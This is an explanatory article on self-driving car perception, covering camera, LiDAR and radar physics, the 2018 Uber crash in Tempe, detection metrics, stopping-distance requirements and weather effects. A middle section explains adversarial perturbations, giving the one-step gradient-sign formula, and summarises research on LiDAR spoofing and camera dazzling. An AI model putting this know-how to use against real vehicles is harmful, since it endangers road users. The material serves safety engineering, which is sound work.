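# LiDAR, cameras and the safety of self-driving perception under noise and attack

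## How a self-driving car perceives the road, and how its inputs go wrong

In a self-driving car, software does the steering, accelerating and braking. To do this, it needs constantly updated information about where the lanes are, what else is on them and how fast each object is moving. Perception is the part of the system that produces this information from sensor readings, mostly from cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. In *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe the usual design as a chain. Perception finds and tracks objects, localization works out where the car is, prediction estimates where the objects will go, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering and brake commands. A sensor error at the start of this chain can grow or disappear before it affects the brakes.

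With driver assistance, a person behind the wheel must watch the road the whole time and take over when the software gets something wrong. A driverless car must handle those errors without a person to take over. Tesla has both kinds on the road. Owners must still supervise its Full Self-Driving software, but the company may lift that requirement in the second quarter of 2027, at first only in zones where its robotaxis already run, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which carries the public in Austin and Dallas, has no steering wheel or pedals, as Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reported in November 2026.

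Both kinds of system have an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light in which the maker intends them to drive. This domain can shrink after cars are on the road. Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reported that the robotaxi company Waymo took its cars off freeways across the United States in November 2026. California's regulator had cited several cases of Waymo cars entering active construction zones.

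### What each sensor measures

A camera records how much light of each colour arrives from each direction. That is enough to read a sign or tell a cyclist from a bollard, but a single image does not directly measure distance. A 1.7 m adult at 50 m and a 1.2 m child at 35 m appear almost the same height in the image. Software has to infer distance from context, apparent motion between frames, or differences between two cameras' images.

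LiDAR measures distance directly. The sensor fires a short pulse of infrared light and times the echo. The pulse travels out and back, so the distance is half the speed of light multiplied by the delay:

d = c · t / 2

Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond and has to go out and back, so each nanosecond of delay corresponds to 15 cm of distance, and an object 100 m away returns its echo after about 667 nanoseconds. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gives almost exactly this figure as the listening window of the Velodyne VLP-16, a common 16-beam unit. A range accuracy of 2 cm requires timing to within about 0.13 nanoseconds. The sensor fires in many directions to build a point cloud, a set of 3D points that each have a brightness value.

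The LiDAR point cloud thins quickly with distance. The VLP-16 spaces its beams 2° apart vertically, which leaves a 1.75 m gap at 50 m, so only one beam or none may hit a standing adult. Units with more beams narrow the gap.

Radar measures distance in the same way with radio waves, and it also measures speed. An approaching object raises the frequency of the echo (the Doppler effect). At 77 GHz, a band that car radars use, a closing speed of 20 m/s shifts the echo by about 10 kHz, so the radar can measure speed without waiting for the object to change position. However, radar returns few points and places them less precisely than LiDAR does.

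Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) list the hardware on the two cars that recorded *nuScenes*, a public driving dataset that researchers still use for comparisons. The list gives a fair idea of the orders of magnitude, though newer sensors do better.

| Sensor | Direct measurement | Specification in nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour and brightness by direction | 1600 × 900 pixels, 12 images a second |
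| LiDAR | Distance by direction | 32 beams, 20 scans a second, up to 70 m, ±2 cm |
| Radar | Distance and closing speed | Up to 250 m, 13 readings a second, ±0.1 km/h |

Weather degrades the three to different degrees, which is one reason for carrying more than one.

### One pedestrian, from first echo to braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's logs to reconstruct what each stage of the software did. The system was a development version and is long obsolete, but few public records show in such detail how every stage of a self-driving system handled one person.

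Perception starts with detecting objects. Cao and colleagues describe how Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, does this with LiDAR. The software discards points that lie off the road, divides the ground within 60 m of the car into a grid of 512 by 512 cells, and summarises the points in each cell with eight numbers, including the number of points and their greatest height. A neural network then estimates the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle. The software groups the cells that score above 0.5 and draws a box around each group. A camera detector does a similar job with pixels, producing labelled boxes in the image.

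In Tempe, the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 m away and travelling at 44 mph. The software labelled her a vehicle. The LiDAR detected her 0.4 seconds later, and the label changed to "other", meaning an unknown object. The label then alternated between "vehicle" and "other" until 2.6 seconds before impact, when it changed to "bicycle" for a while.

The next step is fusion, which combines data from several sensors, either before detection (early) or after each sensor has produced its own detections (late). Uber's software fused all three sensor types and ranked them, giving priority to the most recent observation. Tracking then links detections over time so that the software can estimate where an object is heading. Uber's tracking had a serious flaw, because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed. It also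 treated unknown objects as stationary. As a result, for several seconds the software predicted that a woman walking steadily across the road would either stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane.

The software did not predict that the woman would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid braking violently for false alarms, the planning software then held off the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator time to act. The operator had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the collision, and its designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.

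The NTSB notes that the system reported no sensor failure during the trip. The car also had room to stop. It was 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact, and stopping from that speed within the software's limits (deceleration of 7 m/s², increasing at 5 m/s³) takes about 42 m. A better LiDAR might have made the labels more consistent, but the car's sensors had already detected an object in roughly the right place. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the impact.

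Sensors can also miss an object that is out of view, and software can then adjust only how fast the car approaches. On 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, a Waymo car with no safety operator aboard hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the system detected the child at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, according to Waymo's own model, an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison takes the approach speed as given, but the speed is part of what the regulator is investigating. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the investigation concerns whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo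 vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned the case in November 2026 but gave no outcome.

### Four kinds of bad input

Random noise, the mildest kind of input error, varies from reading to reading with no consistent bias. Examples are a scatter of a centimetre or two in LiDAR ranges and grain in a dark image. Averaging reduces it, so the mean of a hundred independent readings has a tenth of the error of a single reading.

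Corruption is unintended damage to sensor data from a shared cause, such as fog, low sun, a dirty lens or a camera knocked slightly out of alignment. It affects many pixels or points in the same way at the same time, so averaging does not remove it. A hardware fault is a failure of the device or its wiring. The system can easily detect a dead camera, but a camera that keeps sending the same old frame is harder to detect because the picture still looks like a road.

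For these three kinds, a tester can at least measure how often each occurs, for example by recording drives in fog or counting camera failures per million hours, and then weight the results by frequency. An average over a representative sample is meaningful, even if the rare cases are hard to collect.

If a detector fails on one image in a million, the failure hardly matters when images arrive by chance. An attacker, however, chooses the input, so the same failure becomes a serious problem if they can find that image and put it in front of every passing car.

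An attacker can change a detector's score far more than random noise can, even when each input changes only slightly. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n input values, the weights have typical size m, and each input may change by at most ε. Random changes mostly cancel, so the score moves by about εm√n. If an attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the effects add up and the score moves by εmn. A colour image of 1600 by 900 pixels has 4.3 million values, so the attacker's changes move the score roughly 2,000 times as far as random changes of the same size per pixel.

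Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that they behave enough like them for the same trick to work. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input or the scene that someone has chosen to make the algorithm fail. Their one-step recipe for computing one is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and J the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The recipe keeps only the gradient's sign and moves each pixel by ε in that direction, so ε is the size limit on the change to any pixel. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that a larger ε makes the attack succeed more often, but people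 are more likely to see the change.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on small images of handwritten digits. A network that normally misclassified about 1% of the images misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones. Training on random noise of the same size made almost no difference (86.2% or 90.4% wrong, depending on the noise), while training on the altered images themselves reduced the error rate to 17.9%. The exact numbers do not carry over to traffic, but the experiment shows that a network's tolerance of noise is not evidence that it can withstand an attack.

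To use the formula, which requires θ, an attacker needs the network itself and must be able to set every pixel. On the road, he usually has neither the network nor that control over the image. He may instead compute the perturbation on a similar network, since perturbations often transfer between networks, and print it as a sticker. The sticker has to keep working as the car's distance and angle change. For LiDAR, Cao and colleagues assumed full access to Apollo's network, arguing that a determined attacker could reverse-engineer it. When they fired false laser echoes without using that access, they could not create any fake obstacles. Cruder attacks, such as dazzling a camera or drowning out a radar with strong signals, do not require the network, but the attacker still needs a suitable transmitter, a position within range and some knowledge of the sensor.

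### How researchers keep score

The standard score for object detectors is mean average precision, or mAP. A detector attaches a confidence to each box it reports. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence cut-off usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class of object, and mAP is the mean over all classes.

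Datasets differ in what they count as a match. In nuScenes, a predicted box matches if it has the right label and its centre is within a set distance of the object's centre, measured along the ground. The score is averaged over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. The Waymo Open Dataset uses overlap instead, as *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) explains. The volume shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the volume they cover together, must be at least 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians. If a pedestrian's box is 70 cm square and the prediction is the right size but 25 cm too far to one side, the overlap is 0.47, so the prediction fails Waymo's test even though it passes at every nuScenes limit. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) defends the centre-distance rule because it separates finding an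 object from estimating its size, which sparse LiDAR data often cannot support. Both rules are reasonable, but mAP scores from the two datasets are not comparable.

The nuScenes benchmark also has a combined metric, the nuScenes detection score. Half of it is mAP, and the other half reflects errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a person is sitting or standing.

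A detector's average score can hide weaknesses that matter for safety. In 2019, Caesar and colleagues compared a LiDAR detector with a camera detector and found almost the same mean average precision (mAP), 30.5% for LiDAR and 30.4% for the camera. On pedestrians, however, the LiDAR detector scored 59.7% and the camera detector 37.0%, while on bicycles they scored 1.1% and 24.5%. Current detectors do far better, but their averages can still hide such gaps. mAP also doesn't distinguish ten scattered misses from ten in a row, although a car can usually tolerate the scattered ones.

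Researchers usually measure attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that have the intended effect. The rate depends on which effect they count. Cao and colleagues reached about 75%, counting an attack as successful if Apollo's perception system reported a fake obstacle about 5 m ahead. They tested separately, in two simulator scenarios, whether a car would brake for it. Zhang and colleagues stress that a false detection does harm only if it gets through fusion, tracking and planning.

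Closed-loop tests address that gap. In an open-loop test, the software processes a recording, so its output doesn't affect the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what its sensors receive next, as in real driving, and the score counts outcomes such as collisions, broken traffic rules and the share of routes completed. For the Tempe logs, an open-loop detection score would depend on the rule used. The nuScenes rule counts a woman labeled "vehicle" as a miss, however well the box is placed, while a rule that ignored labels would have credited the detector for seconds before the crash. Neither score would have reflected the one second for which the software held off braking, because that delay came after perception.

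## Working out what perception must achieve

A perception requirement starts from the car's stopping distance, which was about 42 m for the test car in Tempe. The sensors and software must find a person in the road before the car is within that distance. The rest of the requirement, such as how often the detector may miss, depends on the stopping distance and on how many crashes the maker is prepared to accept.

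### From speed to detection distance

Stopping distance has two parts. During the reaction time t, from the moment an object comes into view until the brakes act, the car keeps its full speed v. It then brakes at a deceleration a:

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and firm braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 8 m before it brakes and 23 m while braking, about 31 m in all. At 110 km/h the total is about 93 m, three times as far at not quite twice the speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

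Tyre grip limits deceleration to the friction coefficient times 9.8 m/s². *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) gives coefficients of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. A car can therefore brake at 6 m/s² on a dry road, but that is about the most a wet road allows. A more cautious value for a wet road is 4 m/s².

| Speed | Reaction distance (0.5 s) | Total, dry road (6 m/s²) | Total, wet road (4 m/s²) |
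|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 8 m | 31 m | 43 m |
| 110 km/h | 15 m | 93 m | 132 m |

A reaction time of half a second may be optimistic. The same paper cites average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 s for automated cars from Google and Mercedes-Benz in California, with a standard deviation of 0.54 s. At 110 km/h, going from 0.5 s to 0.9 s adds 12 m to the stopping distance. Faster software can therefore make up for a shorter sensor range, up to a point.

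UN Regulation 157 applies a similar calculation to automated lane keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with the two directions of traffic separated. It has been in force since January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). The amended text from the UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, requires a forward detection range of at least 46 m for a top speed of 60 km/h, 110 m for 110 km/h and 150 m for 130 km/h, assuming a deceleration of 5 m/s². Braking from 110 km/h at that rate takes 93 m, which leaves 17 m, or a little over half a second, for the system to react. A car that took 0.9 s to react would need 121 m, so it could meet the minimum range and still hit a stationary obstacle unless it braked harder than 5 m/s², which the regulation allows in an emergency.

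The regulation also requires the car to lower its maximum speed when the road is slippery or when it cannot see as far as usual. Solving the stopping equation for speed gives the limit for a detection range R:

v = √(a²t² + 2aR) − at

If fog cuts the sensing range to 50 m on a wet road, the car should travel no faster than about 65 km/h. A slower car can therefore rely on a weaker sensor, as long as its software accurately estimates that range as conditions change.

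The required range differs by direction. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites work by Ye and Wang that derives both ranges and viewing angles from the geometry of freeway entrances. Regulation 157 has a comparable rule for lane changes. If a car travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway with a 130 km/h limit detects nothing behind it, it must assume before changing lanes that a vehicle just beyond its detection range is approaching at 160 km/h. The lane change must not force that vehicle to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 s into the manoeuvre, and must leave it at least one second's travel behind. The car therefore needs to detect vehicles about 81 m to the rear.

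### How much of a pedestrian the sensor records

A LiDAR may pick up an echo from 100 m away and still give the detector too little to recognise. The number of points on a target depends on its width w, its height h, its distance R and the angles Δθ and Δφ (in radians) between neighbouring points:

N ≈ w · h / (R² · Δθ · Δφ)

A pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall at 100 m spans 0.29° by 0.97°. A LiDAR with points 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically puts 3 or 4 points on her on average, and 2 to 6 in a single scan, depending on where the beams fall. With a spacing of 0.1° in both directions, the average is about 28. These figures are optimistic because they assume that she fills the whole rectangle and that every pulse returns an echo.

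The number of points falls with the square of distance. At 50 m, the same two sensors record about 14 and 112 points. The coarser LiDAR records 4 points at 93 m, the stopping distance from 110 km/h on a dry road, and 2 at 132 m, the stopping distance on a wet road. A wet road therefore halves the data available when the car has to start reacting, even if the rain doesn't affect the sensor.

The same geometry applies to cameras. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a pedestrian emergency-braking system that was designed only for simulation and has a complete, public safety case. Its camera has 752 by 480 pixels and a 45° field of view. At 100 m, a pedestrian is about 15 pixels tall and 4 or 5 wide, and covers roughly 70 pixels. At 50 m, she covers about 280. With a camera that has 3,840 pixels across 60°, she would cover about 940 at 100 m.

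There are far more pixels than LiDAR points here. But if the software estimates the person's distance from her 15-pixel height in the image, a one-pixel error changes the estimate by about 7 m, even when the software has her actual height.

A good point count doesn't guarantee detection, either. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, drove a LiDAR-equipped car towards a pedestrian standing 2 m from the lane. With no attack, one combination of sensor and detector found the pedestrian every time at 50 to 70 m, but only about half the time at 10 to 40 m, where more points should have landed on the target. Engineers can therefore use the point calculation to rule out a sensor, but they need a test to show that the detector works at a given distance.

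### One missed frame and fourteen

At ten scans a second, a car travelling at 60 km/h moves 1.7 m between scans. Missing a pedestrian in one scan therefore reduces the distance available for braking by at most 1.7 m, and usually not at all if the tracker is already following her and predicts her position. Misses become dangerous when they continue until the car can no longer brake in time.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, worked out how long a detector must miss an object to cause a crash in one case. A car with a LiDAR detector approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h and begins to brake gently. If the detector misses the vehicle for nine consecutive frames, the tracker drops it, and the car stops braking and may even accelerate. In the worst case, a 0.48 s interruption in braking that begins 19.65 m from the stopped vehicle makes a crash unavoidable. At ten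 frames a second, that interruption adds five missed frames to the first nine, so the detector must miss at least 14 frames to cause a crash.

On 1,479 ordinary frames from KITTI, a public driving dataset, the detector missed the vehicle ahead 5.2% of the time. A margin for sampling error raised the figure to p = 6.7%. The approach lasts at most 55 frames, and if each miss is independent of the others, the chance of 14 or more is

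P = Σ C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k = 14 to 55

This comes to 1.15 × 10⁻⁵, or about one approach in 87,000. The figure is this low for a detector that misses one frame in fifteen almost entirely because the calculation assumes that misses are independent between frames. If the detector instead never recognised some vehicles and always detected the rest, the same 6.7% per-frame miss rate would mean that it missed one vehicle in fifteen for the whole approach.

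Salay and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They consider independence a reasonable assumption for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in every frame. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that whether a detector finds an object depends largely on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. A dark coat against a dark hedge is still hard to see a tenth of a second later. Suppose that after each miss the detector has a 90% chance of missing the object again in the next frame. A miss then has a 25% chance of lasting at least 14 frames (0.9¹³). If misses were independent, with a 6.7% chance in each frame, that chance would be about 5 in 10¹⁶.

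A requirement should therefore limit runs of misses as well as single ones. SMIRK's requirements allow the detector to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m, and in 99% of five-image sequences it may miss no pedestrian within 80 m more than once. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 7%, the detector would miss the same pedestrian more than once in about 4% of sequences, so the miss rate would have to fall to about 3% to meet the second rule. Even then, the 1% of sequences allowed to fail could all involve the same person. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) is more cautious about the stopped-vehicle case and treats even one missed frame as hazardous if the vehicle is inside a set region ahead.

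### From crashes per million kilometres to misses per encounter

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any part breaking, sets its acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle, as *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) explains. Someone has to translate those criteria for the detector:

allowed misses per encounter = target crashes per million km / (encounters per million km × chance that a lasting miss ends in a crash)

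Suppose a carmaker accepts one collision per 100 million km from missed pedestrians, which is 0.01 per million km. Suppose also that the car must brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 km, and that every miss that lasts too long for the car to brake in time ends in a collision. The system can then miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000 for that long. Proving a rate this low through road testing alone would take an enormous distance.

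Running the formula backwards converts a published miss rate into a crash rate. With ordinary and crowded scenes combined, Salay and colleagues estimate about one lasting miss per 10,000 approaches. They assume an intersection every 500 m with a stopped vehicle at each, which makes 2 million approaches per million km. That implies about 200 crashes per million km, which no maker could accept. The figure is deliberately pessimistic, since few intersections have a stopped vehicle and not every set of 14 misses causes a crash, but it shows that a miss rate of one in 10,000 can still be unsafe when encounters are frequent.

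Almost nine-tenths of that total comes from crowded scenes, although the detector missed slightly fewer vehicles there (4.5%). The team tested on only 67 crowded frames, so allowing for sampling error raised the rate to 11%. More test data might cut the estimate sharply without any change to the detector.

The conversion can also start from the rate of perception errors. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates how often a car on a highway is in a situation where a severe error could cause harm, and finds that only 19.9% of severe errors can become failures of the vehicle. The permitted error rate is then about five times the permitted failure rate. A maker who has already counted only dangerous encounters must not also apply this factor, because that would exclude the same harmless kilometres twice. The model also assumes that misses do not depend on speed, which holds only while the sensor's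 range exceeds the car's stopping distance.

### The cost of braking for nothing

The requirement needs a limit on false alarms as well as misses, because a maker could reduce misses by having the car brake at the slightest sign of a person. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* classes the resulting false braking as a potentially fatal hazard that the driver has almost no chance to counteract. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) treats false detections as a matter of comfort rather than safety. That may be fair on an empty road, but braking hard with a truck close behind is dangerous.

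SMIRK allows false detections in 0.1% of images. At ten images a second, a detector running continuously at that rate would raise 36 false alarms an hour. SMIRK uses its detector only when the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision, which means that far fewer false alarms would trigger braking.

Waiting for several frames to agree also removes many false alarms, but it takes time. Requiring five scans instead of one adds 0.4 s, in which a car travels 7 m at 60 km/h and 12 m at 110 km/h. Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe was equivalent to about 20 m at the car's initial speed. A stricter limit on false alarms therefore requires a longer detection range.

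The detector's confidence threshold involves the same trade-off, and a threshold that works in one condition may fail in another. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* gives the example of choosing a threshold on nearby objects and then using it unchanged on distant ones. The maker has to test whether the target still holds for the distant objects. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) therefore recommend specifying the detection range, permitted uncertainty and timing for each driving scenario, along with the lighting, clothing and occlusion that the system must handle.

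### A specimen requirement

The example below is for a driverless car on city streets at up to 60 km/h. It uses the illustrative crash target and encounter rate from above, both of which a real manufacturer would have to justify.

Attacks need a separate clause, because an attacker chooses the moment, so stating a frequency means little. SMIRK's developers gave security a low priority because they considered it outside the scope of their safety process. The experiments by Sato and colleagues suggest a concrete attacker, someone at the roadside aiming a laser at a car up to 110 m away and travelling at 60 km/h. Hiding an object requires keeping the attack going for several consecutive frames, while a false object may cause hard braking within a few. The clause therefore has to cover both hidden and false objects.

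| Clause | Specimen requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Any upright pedestrian at least 1.1 m tall and 0.3 m wide, in any clothing; a separate requirement covers people sitting or lying in the road | Smallest child the maker expects to meet |
| Distance | First detection by 50 m and a confirmed track by 43 m | Wet-road stopping distance, plus 7 m for five scans to agree |
| Weather | Day and night, dry and wet roads; in fog or heavy rain the car slows until it can stop within its actual detection range | Stopping equation solved for speed |
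| Misses | No confirmed track by 43 m in at most 1 encounter in 100,000, in each weather and lighting condition separately | 0.01 collisions per million km, 1,000 encounters per million km |
| False alarms | At most one needless hard braking per 100,000 km | Also 0.01 collisions per million km, if one such braking in 1,000 causes a crash |
| Attacker | Against one roadside laser within 110 m, whose operator knows the LiDAR model and its scan timing, the car neither hits the pedestrian nor brakes hard for a false object; it may slow down and stop | Attack conditions in Sato and colleagues |

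At 50 m, the coarser of the two LiDARs above would record about 5 points per scan on a child of the minimum size, and the finer one would record about 43.

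## Choosing the sensors

In clear daylight, a camera, a LiDAR and a radar can each detect a pedestrian at 50 m, the distance set in the specimen requirement. The choice depends on which capabilities each one loses at night, in low sun and in bad weather, and on whether the car has another sensor that still works in those conditions.

### Fog

CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) quotes a talk in which Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, credited radar, not LiDAR, with getting through fog, rain and snow. Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand*, which reported on the talk in August 2026 with a shorter quotation, repeated the common belief that LiDAR works normally in fog.

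Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, tested four car LiDARs in a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France. A helper carried a board with 90% reflectivity away from the sensors until they could no longer detect it. When visibility was below 40 m, all four stopped detecting the board before it was 25 m away.

Fog droplets scatter and absorb the laser light both on its way out and on its way back. In simplified form, the power equation that Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020) give in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* is

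P ∝ (β / R²) · e^(−2αR)

P is the power of the echo, β is the share of light the object reflects, R is the object's distance, and α is the rate at which fog removes light. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance over which a beam loses 95% of its light, so α is about 3/V. At 40 m visibility, the echo from an object 23 m away has 3% of its clear-air strength.

In clear air, two of the tested LiDARs can detect an object that reflects 80% of the light at 120 m. At 40 m visibility, the equation gives a range of about 23 m for the white board, which agrees with the test. For an object that reflects 10%, such as a dark coat, the two LiDARs' range falls from 50 m in clear air to about 16 m in this fog. A car that can detect objects only 16 m ahead on a wet road should travel no faster than about 34 km/h.

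In fog, LiDAR detects real dark objects less well than the equation predicts. Li and colleagues used the same chamber to test a Velodyne UltraPuck, which has a range of 200 m for a target that reflects 80% of the light. The sensor gave the right distance to one point on a board that reflected 5%, placed 15 m away, only once visibility had risen to 77 m. The equation puts the threshold at 37 m, but it leaves out the film of water that darkens a wet surface and the echoes from droplets close to the sensor, which the LiDAR reports as objects at false, short distances. At 40 m visibility, the lower half of a pedestrian dummy 15 m away barely appeared in the point cloud. Two traffic signs at the same distance appeared in full even at 15 m visibility, because their coating sends light straight back to its source.

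The chamber is only 30 m long and these sensors are several years old, so the exact ranges do not carry over to new models. Waymo (2026) says its current LiDAR penetrates weather better than the previous one, but gives no ranges. More laser power would help less in fog than in clear air. In the example above, ten times the power would extend the range on the dark coat from 50 m to 158 m in clear air, but only from 16 m to 25 m in the fog.

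By day, a camera may see farther in fog than a LiDAR, because daylight reflected from an object crosses the fog between them only once, while a LiDAR pulse crosses it twice. At 40 m visibility, an object 16 m away keeps about 30% of its contrast. At night the camera loses this advantage, because the headlight beam also crosses the fog twice and lights up the droplets in front of the car.

Radar waves at 77 GHz are 3.9 mm long, about a hundred times the width of even a large fog droplet, so fog scatters them only slightly. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023) modelled radar and LiDAR over 200 m and found that fog weakened the LiDAR signal considerably but left the radar signal largely unaffected.

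### Rain, snow, dust and dirt

Rain weakens a LiDAR's signal less than fog does. A litre of water in raindrops 1 mm across blocks about a hundredth as much light as a litre in droplets 0.01 mm across, because large drops have far less surface for their volume. Raindrops still produce false points, and the pattern differs between sensors. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) compared two LiDAR models on the same drive through heavy rain. One, a 905 nm unit, produced scattered false points, which are fairly easy to recognise as noise. The other's false points could form clusters like those from a real object, and the software needed the brightness of the points to detect the rain's effect on the data. A rain filter that works on one LiDAR therefore needs to be tested again on another.

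Falling snow also produces false LiDAR points and hides distant objects from cameras. Settled snow covers the lane markings, and no sensor on the car can detect them through it.

The evidence on dust is mixed. Bijelic and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which laser sensors detected the dust but not the obstacles behind it. In his talk, Dolgov showed a dust storm in Phoenix in which LiDAR detected a pedestrian who was barely visible to the cameras. Both results are plausible because dust clouds vary in density. Many LiDARs record more than one echo per pulse, so they can detect both thin dust and a person behind it, but dense dust leaves too little light for the second echo.

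A drop of water or a patch of mud can block part of a camera's picture, however good the camera is. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* tells owners to clean all the cameras before each drive and warns that self-driving features may be unavailable if something obstructs or blinds one. A robotaxi has no owner to do this, so Waymo builds cleaning systems into its cameras. A LiDAR's window must also be clean. Radar tolerates a thin layer of dirt, but wet snow or ice on its cover can block it.

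### Darkness and low sun

At night, the number of photons that reach each pixel limits what a camera can detect. The count varies randomly by about its square root, so a pixel that collects 10,000 photons has 1% noise and one that collects 100 has 10%. If an animal is 5% brighter than the road, a single pixel can show the difference with 10,000 photons but not with 100. Software can average neighbouring pixels to reduce the noise, but this removes detail.

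In October 2026 Tesla extended its robotaxi hours in Austin from 10 pm to 11 pm, still an hour short of the midnight closing time at launch in June 2025. Elon Musk said that the main remaining problem was avoiding pets at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, argues that LiDAR would solve this problem because it emits its own light.

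LiDAR solves the lighting problem, but a kitten is also small. At 31 m, the dry-road stopping distance from 60 km/h, a LiDAR with points 0.1° apart would place about 13 points per scan on a kitten measuring 25 by 15 cm. It would place only one or two if the points were 0.2° apart in one direction and 0.4° in the other. A car with a coarse LiDAR might therefore still run over the kitten.

A thermal camera records the heat objects emit at wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometres. It can pick out a warm animal or person against a cool road in complete darkness, and oncoming headlights don't dazzle it. The contrast shrinks on a hot day, when the road may be as warm as a person. Thermal cameras also have fewer pixels than ordinary cameras and cannot read traffic lights, so they can only supplement other sensors.

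Low sun causes the opposite problem. Bright parts of the scene saturate the camera's pixels, and light scattered by the lens or a dirty cover spreads a haze over the rest of the picture. A camera with a wide dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest levels it can record at once, saturates less but is just as affected by the haze. Radar works just as well when a car drives into a blinding sunset. Dolgov said the same of LiDAR, but a LiDAR that faces the sun picks up some sunlight at its own wavelength, which adds noise and can shorten its range.

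### What a better sensor buys

A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest levels it can capture in one image. Makers express it in decibels, as 20 times the base-10 logarithm of that ratio. A 60 dB camera covers a ratio of 1,000 to 1, and a 120 dB camera covers a million to 1, enough to keep detail in a shadow beside a sunlit road. Many cameras reach this range by combining several exposures, which can blur a moving object or make it appear twice.

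Higher resolution puts more pixels on a distant pedestrian, but quadrupling the pixels on a chip of the same size leaves each with a quarter of the light and twice the relative noise. Waymo's newest camera has 17 megapixels, and the company says it costs no more than a traditional automotive camera.

A LiDAR's advertised range can mislead buyers because makers often quote it for a bright object. Buyers should ask for the range at 10% reflectivity instead. In clear air, range grows with the square root of reflectivity, so a unit that reaches 200 m on an 80% target reaches about 71 m at 10% and 50 m at 5%. The stopping distance from 110 km/h on a wet road is 132 m, and a LiDAR would need a range of about 370 m on an 80% target to detect a 10% target that far away.

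Most car LiDARs use light at 905 nm, but some use 1550 nm. The front of the eye absorbs most 1550 nm light before it reaches the retina, so safety rules allow a stronger beam. But water absorbs 1550 nm light over 100 times more strongly than 905 nm light, according to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021). It cites results in which 905 nm reached twice as far as 1550 nm in heavy rain (25 mm an hour) and 60% farther in fog, and reports that snow reflects about 97% less light at 1550 nm. *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025) repeats the fog figure. However, *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023) finds that 1550 nm units appear to perform better in heavy fog because they emit more power.

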